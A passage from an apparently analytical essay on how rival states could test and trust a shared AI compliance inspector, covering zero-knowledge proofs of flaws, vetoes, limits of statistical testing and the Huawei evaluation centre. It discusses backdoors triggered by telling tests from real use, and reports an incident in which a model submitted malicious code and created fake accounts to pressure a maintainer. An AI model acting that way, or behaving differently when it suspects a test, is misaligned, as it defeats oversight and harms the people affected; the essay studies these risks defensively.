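A party that wants to block an inspector could look for similar bugs and forge a proof of a flaw that does not exist. Both sides would therefore have to examine the checking program as carefully as the inspector's output filter, and preferably prove mathematically that the program is correct.

Google's secret did not last long either. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, matched the circuits about two months after the proof appeared. Gidney, who was in the group that published the proof, explains that the group's earlier papers had already described the main technique, and that knowing a solution exists can help others find it. A proof also attracts attention and shows spies whom to target. Gidney now thinks the group should have published openly.

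A rival that receives a proof of a flaw in an inspector would be in an even better position than Schrottenloher, because it may have the inspector's weights and can test each guess immediately. A zero-knowledge proof may therefore keep a failing case secret for only a few weeks or months. It could keep the method used to find the flaw secret for longer, since the rival might find the same flaw in another way.

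### What a proof would cost for an AI inspector

A language model does billions of multiplications for each token, a word or piece of a word, so proving its output is much harder than proving a run of ordinary software. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparation. Such a pass covers 2,048 tokens. If the cost grew only in proportion to length, a file of 100,000 tokens would take

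803 × 100,000 / 2,048 ≈ 39,000 seconds

or about 11 hours. The actual time would be longer because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, and that part of the work grows with the square of the length.

Newer systems are much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. Also in November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token.

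| System | Model | Measured speed | 100,000 tokens at that speed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens in 803 s | 11 hours | Approximates some steps of the model |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | 110 tokens per second | 15 minutes | Handles 1,024 tokens at a time |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 16,384 tokens in 398 s | 40 minutes | Not zero-knowledge |

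The estimates for 100,000 tokens are too low. In Sable, relating tokens to one another takes about half the work at 16,384 tokens. A 100,000-token file is 6.1 times as long, so that half would grow by a factor of 6.1² and the other half by 6.1. The proof would take about 8,600 seconds, or 2.4 hours, and would need more memory than the chip has, since the 16,384-token proof already used three-quarters of the chip's memory.

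But the finder chooses the failing case and can look for a short one. Sable proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. An inspector's verdict is also much easier to prove than a long answer. By default, FlashProve proves only one token of output, which is enough for "compliant" if the inspector answers without first writing out its reasoning. Checking a 19 MB FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds.

Computing time is therefore no longer the main obstacle, at least for short cases, but none of these systems fully meets a finder's needs. FlashProve hides the model's weights from a customer who knows the prompt, whereas a finder has to hide the input from a rival that may already have the weights. Sable reveals some values from the calculation, which could give away information about the input.

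*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a design that does hide prompts. Its main complete test used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet proved that this faster version hides everything it should. The design also checks only a sample of the calculation, so with the default settings it could accept a reply even if almost half its tokens were wrong. That would make it useless for a one-word verdict, so the finder would need a version that always checks the verdict.

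The proofs in FlashProve and Sable also cover a slightly different model from the one that normally runs. They replace its rounded decimal arithmetic with whole numbers, so that every step has one exact result. In Solberg's tests on a 32-billion-weight model, the whole-number version produced a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, so a case that fools the original might not fool the version in the proof, or vice versa.

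The parties could avoid this mismatch by adopting a whole-number model as their frozen inspector. Solberg's version scored 81.8% on a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 83.2% for the original, so the loss of accuracy may be acceptable. A whole-number model would also give the same output on every type of chip, which would end the disputes over rounding. The parties would have to choose it before testing, since it is a different model with its own error rates.

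A full proof would also have to cover the inspector's search and file-reading tools. Google's proof suggests that this is feasible for tools that run for a few billion steps, but the checking software would be larger and have more places for bugs. FlashProve comes with a slow reference verifier that Anthropic has proved correct against a formal description of the system. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the formal description and the running code all match.

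### Checking that the input breaks the rule

A proof can only use a rule that a program can check, and this limit is harder to overcome than the amount of computation a proof requires. Cuéllar and colleagues could define a memory error exactly, as an attempt to read or write outside the permitted area, but there is no such definition of a conversation that helps someone commit fraud.

The finder could use a second AI model as the definition of a violation and prove that this model classifies x as a violation while the inspector classifies it as compliant. This would take roughly twice as much computation if the models are the same size. The proof would show only that the two models classify x differently, and the finder could have searched for a harmless file that the second model misclassifies.

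A better solution is to have people judge the violations in advance. The parties agree on a list V of files that clearly break the rule. The finder then proves that its secret input is one of these files with a short addition:

x = v + d, where v is in V and d has at most 200 characters

The proof would show that a short addition can hide a known violation, without revealing the addition or which file the finder used. A simple program can check this without deciding what fraud is. The parties have to choose violations that no honest addition could excuse. Otherwise, a note that a customer cancelled a job before it ran, for example, might make the record compliant.

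This approach suits backdoor triggers and planted commands. It does not cover a host that rewrites a whole conversation to disguise it, so someone who finds that kind of flaw would probably need human examiners.

Leaks are easier to define because the finder does not have to show that a rule was broken. Cuéllar and colleagues define a leak as two runs whose inputs differ only in secret data but whose public outputs differ. For an inspector, the finder could prove that it knows two files, identical except for a secret key that has nothing to do with the rule, on which the inspector gives different answers:

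M(x₁) ≠ M(x₂)

A single such pair could be an ordinary inconsistency. To show a usable channel, the finder would have to prove that the answer follows a chosen bit of the key across many randomly chosen keys.

Proofs could be especially useful to a host that finds false alarms in its own confidential records. It could prove that the inspector flags a record whose fingerprint is on its signed list. To show that the flag is wrong, it would also have to prove that the record complies, which is just as difficult when the rule needs judgement.

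### When a proof does not help with the repair

A zero-knowledge proof may convince the builder that a flaw exists without helping the builder fix it. Without the input, the builder cannot see which words caused the model's error, look for similar cases or check whether a repair has worked. Trail of Bits likewise says that a proof can show a software repair is urgent but does not replace eventually disclosing the details.

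The builder could guess the flaw's cause and attempt a repair. If there were 30 plausible causes and each attempt took two weeks, the builder would need an average of 15.5 attempts, or 31 weeks. If the finder revealed enough to narrow the list to five causes, the average would fall to three attempts, or six weeks. The finder would have to report after each attempt whether the flaw remained. It could lie to prolong the process, so each claim that the flaw remains should come with a new proof that includes the new version's fingerprint.

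Live demonstrations and secret examinations can both justify rejecting the inspector, removing a rule it cannot judge reliably, or adding a second inspector from a different builder, even if the builder never sees the case. But the builder will usually need to see at least one failing case to repair the model.

### A veto without reasons

A party can also reject an inspector without saying why. A veto shows only that the party is unwilling to rely on this version, but it lets a party whose evidence comes from a spy avoid revealing that source.

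Even a veto can hint at a party's objection. If the party rejects versions 1 and 3 but accepts versions 2 and 4, the builder can compare them and guess the reason. The greater danger is that a party will use vetoes to delay an agreement it no longer wants, or to push for an inspector from its own country.

States already have a similar right over human inspectors. A country can reject an inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes, and the agency can refer the matter to its board if repeated refusals impede its work. Rivals testing an AI inspector could likewise give each party a few vetoes. With two vetoes each and a three-month retest after each one, a party could stall for six months before it had to produce evidence.

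They could also make each veto costly. Suppose a party believes with probability p that the inspector has a flaw, and that relying on a flawed inspector would cost it H. Delay is worth D to a party that is only stalling. A cost of K for each veto deters the staller but not the honest party if

D < K < p × H

With D = 5, p = 90% and H = 40, the burden on the party should be between 5 and 36. It could be funding the next round of tests or accepting human inspectors at the party's own sites in the meantime. The second would deter a party that wants time to break the rules. But if blocking the agreement were worth 50 to a party, no burden in that range would stop it. A high burden would also discourage an honest party with a well-founded but uncertain suspicion.

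No agreement can make a state rely on an inspector it distrusts. The limit on vetoes mainly determines when a state's further refusals count as leaving the agreement.

### From least to most revealing

The parties could combine the five routes and let the objecting party reveal more only when it has to:

1. **Seal the evidence.** The party gives the other side fingerprints of the failing case and of a description of the method, so that it cannot change either later.
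2. **Veto.** The party uses one of its vetoes, gives no reason, and adoption stops for a fixed period.
3. **Give a zero-knowledge proof.** If a program can check the violation, the party proves that the sealed case fools the frozen inspector. The other side learns the type of flaw and the size limits in the statement.
4. **Demonstrate the flaw live.** If the parties distrust the proof software or no suitable proof exists, the party demonstrates its method on ten items that the other side picks. The other side also learns which kinds of item the method works on.
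5. **Submit to a secret examination.** If the flaw depends on rewriting the violation itself, agreed examiners look at the case and report only whether it is valid.
6. **Hand over the failing case.** The parties first agree how serious the flaw is, who will repair it and how they will retest the result. The party then reveals the case, which the other side checks against its fingerprint.

A sealed machine could replace the proof in step 3 if both sides trust its hardware. The method stays secret unless the party chooses to share it.

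The rules should reward a party for going further. A party that stops at step 2 loses its veto, but it gets the veto back if it succeeds at step 3, 4 or 5, and the other side must then accept that this version of the inspector has a flaw. The builder would have to attempt a repair only after step 6, because before then it may not know what to repair. A party that wants a quick repair, for example because the inspector raises false alarms on its honest records, can go straight to step 6.

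## What a pass justifies

An inspector passes when neither party has an unanswered objection to it. The parties then have to decide how far to rely on its reports. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) advises that anyone who calls software dependable should state exactly what they are claiming, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The record of a pass might state:

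- The result applies only to the version with the recorded fingerprint.
- The inspector made no errors on 30,000 compliant files or on 300 violations of each agreed kind.
- On files like these, the false-alarm rate is therefore below 0.01%, and the missed-violation rate for each kind is below 1%, each with 95% confidence.
- Six testers with the weights and automated tools searched for seven weeks and reported no flaw that remains unrepaired.

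This record covers almost none of what the parties want to know, which is how the inspector will treat a rival's real files next year, when the rival may be trying to fool it.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is a poor guide to later use if the inspector behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. The figure does not show that the model was sure, or that it changed its behaviour.

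Anthropic's own audit of the model came closer to measuring an effect. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema notes that 43% of transcripts met both conditions, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models (*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

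Even organisations with deep access to a model can disagree about why it does well on a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar tests. Better training could explain the improvement, and so could the models' awareness that they were being tested. Rivals would face the same question whenever a retrained inspector scored higher.

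An inspector that recognises tests could cause trouble even if nobody designed it to, for example by reading more files when it suspects a test. A hostile builder could also use the difference between tests and real inspections as a trigger, making the inspector strict with anything that looked like a test and lenient with one host's real records. Testers would then have no secret phrase to find. Banerjee and Aarne warn of secret loyalties that need no specific trigger, though they thought current models lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness, including the ability to recognise a test, to scheme for an attacker.

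Models also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had access to the real internet and had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

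Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An inspector that made the same mistake might dismiss a real violation as an invented example.

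Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Rivals should apply the same rule when the inspector fails a test case. Otherwise, a builder could excuse any failure by arguing that the inspector was less careful only because it had detected that nothing was at stake.

### What realistic test files can fix

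A frozen inspector without memory can react only to what is in front of it. If test files were statistically identical to real records, it could not treat the two differently. Suppose that, given an even mixture of test files and real ones, the best possible method of telling them apart is right with probability ½ + δ/2. Then

error rate in use ≤ error rate in the test + δ

If the best method is right 55% of the time, δ is 10%. A measured error rate of 0.01% then guarantees only that the rate in use is below 10.01%. In the worst case, the inspector makes its extra errors exactly where real files differ from test files. An honest model would probably do much better, but a dishonest one might not.

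To guarantee a rate below 0.02%, the parties would have to show that no method guesses correctly more than 50.005% of the time. Even 100 million guesses would leave a margin of error as large as the difference they were trying to measure. The parties could also test only the methods they know of, and the inspector might use a cue they had overlooked.

Realistic files are still useful because they remove the obvious cues. The testers can also look for the effect that cheema says is missing from Anthropic's report. They could run each file twice, once with a note calling it an exercise and once with the paperwork of a real inspection, and count the verdicts that change. Many changes would be a clear warning, but few changes would be weaker evidence, since the inspector may have recognized both versions as tests.

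Records made two years after adoption will mention chips, AI models and events that nobody could have written about during the test. An inspector could tell from those details alone that it was in real use and not being tested.

### From few errors to almost none

The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the error rate, and a party may hope the true rate is far lower. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why feasible testing can rarely show this. Their main example is aircraft, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

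Suppose a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no earlier opinion about its reliability. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running for as long again. An observer has to watch it run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure to have an even chance of another billion.

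The same formula works with files instead of hours. An inspector that has handled 30,000 files without an error has an even chance of handling the next 30,000 without one. At a million files a day, it would handle 30,000 in 43 minutes. Its chance of getting through a whole day without an error is 30,000/1,030,000, or about 3%.

Earlier knowledge about the system can improve these odds, but only if it is very strong. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failure must practically believe this before testing starts. A builder's record doesn't justify so strong a belief. If all eight of a builder's previous inspectors had proved sound, and nothing else were known, the chance that the ninth would be sound is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%.

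Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns because the frequent ones show up first. In one military control system, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. An airline can tolerate a fault that rare, but a host that wants to cheat can search for one and use it every day.

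Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed the replies to their argument. The most useful reply for an inspector is that faster computers now make very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but point out that the test itself is then open to doubt, including the program that decides which answers are right.

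Suppose a computer writes 30 million files that are meant to be compliant, to test an inspector that raises a false alarm once in ten million. The inspector will raise about three false alarms. If one file in 100,000 contains an accidental violation, the inspector's verdict may differ from the label on another 300 files. People could recheck all of these disagreements by hand, but that wouldn't catch files on which the labelling program and the inspector make the same mistake.

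Other engineers replied that probabilities should not be applied to design faults because they encourage self-delusion, and that the solution is better engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini respond that choosing between practices already involves judging which will lead to fewer accidents. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

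They now put more weight on evidence that a program has no faults, which does not require counting failures. That could work for an inspector's output filter, but not for the model's judgement. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 similarly recognises that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, though it recommends using them.

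A party's remaining doubt also limits what it can claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how to make cautious claims when an expert is not certain of them. Suppose a party is 95% sure that an inspector misses fewer than 0.01% of violations and knows nothing about the other 5%. In the worst case, the inspector misses everything if the party is wrong, so the average miss rate is

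0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5%

For ordinary errors this is far too gloomy, but for a backdoor it is realistic.

### When both parties pass it

If each party's test would miss one flaw in ten, the two tests together would miss one in 100 only if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite three experiments on programs that separate teams wrote for the same task, including one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their failures had been independent. The teams sometimes made similar errors. Some inputs were also harder than others, so if one program failed on an input, another was more likely to fail on it too.

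Those teams were writing software, but teams that test it will also share blind spots. Suppose an inspector has 100 flaws. Both parties are certain to find the 80 easy ones, and each has a 50% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. Each party then misses 10 flaws on average. If all 100 flaws were equally hard to find, both parties would miss the same flaw only once on average (100 × 0.1 × 0.1), but here they both miss 5 (20 × ½ × ½). Using the same AI tools would raise that number further. A second inspector from a different builder has the same weakness, since a record that confuses one language model may well confuse another.

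The other party's pass adds no evidence about whether that party planted a backdoor, so each party has only its own test to rely on for that.

### What a rival's acceptance shows

A party may take some comfort from the fact that its rival, with all its experts, has agreed to use the same inspector. Suppose the party thinks there is a 20% chance that the inspector has a flaw that would let the rival cheat. The rival finds such a flaw with probability f and reports what it finds with probability r. If it accepts the inspector whenever it has nothing to report, the chance that the flaw exists after it accepts is

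0.2(1 − fr) / (1 − 0.2fr)

| What the rival does | Chance of the flaw after it accepts |
|---|---|
| Always hides such flaws | 20% |
| Finds half and reports half of those | 16% |
| Finds half and reports all of those | 11% |
| Finds 90% and reports all of those | 2% |

The party cannot observe r, and it would be unwise to assume that r is high for a flaw the rival could use.

A rival's acceptance can even be evidence that the inspector is flawed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the inspector has a flaw the rival could use to cheat, and that the rival would always find such a flaw. The rival always accepts an inspector it knows how to cheat, but accepts one without such a flaw only 60% of the time, because it dislikes effective inspection. Its acceptance then raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 29%. If a rival suddenly drops its objections and wants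 to adopt the inspector quickly, the other party should examine the inspector more closely.

The rival's acceptance is better evidence that the inspector lacks flaws that would hurt the rival, such as leaking the rival's own secrets. If the inspector leaked every host's secrets in the same way, a competent rival would probably have objected, unless it wanted to learn the other side's secrets more than it wanted to protect its own.

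### Huawei's source code in Britain

The nearest real case is Britain's years of examining software from Huawei, a Chinese supplier it did not fully trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine equipment that Huawei sold to British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as staff in Britain's intelligence services, and they could examine the source code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led technical oversight, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

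A board with members from the government, the telecoms industry and Huawei judged the centre's results. In 2016, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre's work had given assurance that risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. Two years later, after more examination had lowered the board's confidence, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance".

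In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board said it could not be confident that the source code inspected in Banbury was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into working software was so disorderly that the centre struggled to reproduce the software. The board said that even a match would provide no assurance about quality or security.

The centre had matched eight product builds by the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), but the assurance was still limited. British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. It had also found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and Huawei introduced another major flaw while repairing them. The number of reported flaws rose sharply that year, which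 the NCSC attributed to the centre's growing skill and some badly written components, not to worse products.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. This finding is useful but limited, because an attacker can exploit an ordinary programming mistake as effectively as a deliberately planted flaw.

An AI inspector avoids some of these problems. A fingerprint shows that the tested version is the one in use, and there should be one version instead of five. But it is harder to examine because engineers can read source code but not weights. The British arrangement was also one-sided, since Huawei did not get to examine British equipment in return. Huawei also had a commercial reason to cooperate.

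The board could give even limited assurance only because the centre had made the defects "fairly well understood" in Britain, so the NCSC could order repairs in an emergency. An inspector with many known and repaired flaws may therefore deserve more trust than one with no recorded flaws, if the second has none only because its testers were less skilled.

### Security theatre

In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, Johnston and Warner warn about measures that look like security but would hardly slow down a determined adversary. Their job at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States was to find ways to defeat security equipment. They list 25 signs that a measure is mostly theatre, including great urgency to deploy it and claims that nobody can defeat it.

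They count 17 of the 25 signs (68%) as applying to information barriers for warheads, compared with 24% for the rule that two people must be present near nuclear material. They think engineers can build a barrier that works and keeps secrets, but they doubt that anyone can make its results believable to inspectors if the host builds and operates it.

The score is the judgement of two sceptics and gives every sign equal weight, so the percentages mean little. But several signs do fit an AI inspector. One is that outsiders look for weaknesses only when the design is nearly complete and major changes have become too expensive. An acceptance test on a frozen version comes at that stage. Rivals should also let their attackers try early prototypes, even if those results don't count towards a pass.

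Johnston and Warner also think that hidden switches and software tampering get too much attention, because other attacks are more likely. A host may find it easier to hide incriminating records from an inspector than to plant a backdoor in it. No test of the inspector, however thorough, can establish whether the host will show it everything.

They see some value in theatre. A weak measure can give human inspectors a reason to enter a site, where they learn a great deal from looking around and talking to staff. It can also serve as a placeholder in a treaty until something better is ready. It does harm when governments mistake it for real security or let it replace something stronger. An AI inspector is particularly likely to replace something stronger, because its main attraction is that the host doesn't have to admit people.

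### Matching the use to the evidence

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing a system so that its software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable. They cite guidelines for British nuclear plants under which engineers could not assume, whatever the evidence, that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The plants relied on separate safety mechanisms for any further reliability they needed. Rivals can similarly avoid needing an ultra-reliable inspector by limiting what follows automatically from its report.

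The evidence the parties need depends on the harm a wrong report would do. In the earlier example, the inspector checks a million items a day and catches nine of the ten violations. An analyst can put up with alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose the parties want at least one alarm in ten to be real before they send people to a site, and 99 in 100 before a penalty takes effect automatically.

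| Use of an alarm | Share of alarms that are real | Highest false-alarm rate | Compliant files to test without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory flag for an analyst | About 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Trigger for human inspection | 10% | 1 in 12,000 | 37,000 |
| Automatic penalty | 99% | 1 in 11 million | 33 million |

A modest test is enough to justify using the inspector's flags as advice. A serious test could justify letting them trigger human inspections, though this slightly exceeds the British nuclear limit. Present evidence cannot justify automatic penalties, because nobody could prepare and correctly label the 33 million realistic files required, or show that the inspector treats them like real ones.

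The table also assumes a host that cheats ten times a day. If a host cheated once a month, violations would be 300 times rarer, and the false-alarm rate required for human inspection would have to fall to about one in 3.7 million. Showing that rate would take 11 million clean files. When a host is mostly honest, an alarm should therefore lead first to a simpler step, such as a second check by a different model or a request for an explanation. Inspectors should travel only if doubts remain.

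The use of compliance reports needs stricter limits than the use of alarms. If the parties add an inspector without relaxing their existing checks, a missed violation leaves them no worse off than before. If they cancel human inspections because the inspector reports compliance, a single backdoor could hide every violation. No acceptance test can justify cancelling them, because it would miss an undetectable backdoor. The parties could reasonably use compliance reports to choose which sites human inspectors visit first, as long as every site still has some chance of a visit.

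The host must separately decide which records to show the inspector, given the risk of leaks. If a proof caps the number of bits that can pass the output filter, the host can show only records from which it could tolerate leaking that many bits.

### Expiry dates

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a system before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An acceptance test is an audit, so the parties also need rules for monitoring the inspector and investigating incidents once it is in use.

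A pass should expire, so that somebody has to renew the evidence behind it. Otherwise the inspector stays in use until somebody proves a flaw, however old the evidence becomes. The British centre aimed to re-examine every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years. An inspector's pass could last until the next yearly search for new flaws.

A pass should also end early if the host's records change enough to fall outside the tested range, for example because of a new type of chip or a new language in the customer data.

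Like a scheduled retest, an expiry date gives a party that regrets the agreement a way out, because it can refuse to renew the pass. The parties can weaken this tactic by reducing the inspector's role in stages after a pass expires. An inspector that could trigger human inspections would be limited to giving advisory flags until it passed again. Neither side could then stop inspection just by letting a pass expire.

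### Surprise tests in service

While the inspector is in use, the monitoring party can plant violations among the host's real records. For example, if the rules forbid the host's chatbot from helping with fraud, the monitoring party can open ordinary accounts and ask it for that help. When the chatbot complies, the conversation enters the host's records looking like any other customer's. This is the best available way to keep the inspector from recognizing a test, because the host's own systems produce almost everything around the planted request.

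The monitoring party should first give the host a fingerprint of its list of planted violations. It later reveals the list itself, so that nobody punishes the host for those violations and both sides can count how many the inspector flagged. Suppose the inspector normally catches 90% of such violations, and the parties treat six or fewer catches out of ten as a warning. A healthy inspector would cause a false warning about 1% of the time. An inspector whose catch rate had fallen to 50% would trigger the warning 83% of the time. A monthly test of this size would probably show a serious decline within two months.

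These tests measure how well the inspector handles violations that nobody is hiding from it. A host that knew a trigger would add it only to its own violations, and the inspector would still catch the planted ones. The monitoring party also can't plant a secret training run inside a rival's data centre, so the host would have to stage violations of training rules under joint supervision, which gives it advance notice.

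Monitoring may also become harder. AISI's December report concludes that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. Good results from surprise tests one year are therefore no reason to run fewer the next.

### The right to withdraw

A party needs the right to stop relying on the inspector even if it cannot show a failing case. In July 2020, Britain's NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) attributes this advice to concern that new American trade rules would affect the ability of the NCSC and HCSEC to provide sufficient assurance. A party to an inspection agreement should likewise be able to withdraw if it can no longer test the inspector, for example because it has lost access to the chips on which the frozen version runs.

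Withdrawal is only useful if the party has something to fall back on. In 2018, the oversight board and the British operators decided that Huawei equipment could not keep using an outdated operating system. At the end of 2020, a quarter of the affected circuit boards were still in service and awaiting repair or replacement. Rivals can switch off an AI inspector immediately, but they cannot quickly rebuild a corps of human inspectors once they have dismissed it. They should keep enough trained people, with agreed rights of entry, to take over for a few months.

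The right should cover a party's reliance on reports about its rival, not its duty to host inspections. Otherwise, a country about to break the rules could escape inspection by declaring it had lost confidence in the inspector. A host that really fears a leak could still refuse the inspector, but it would have to admit human inspectors instead.
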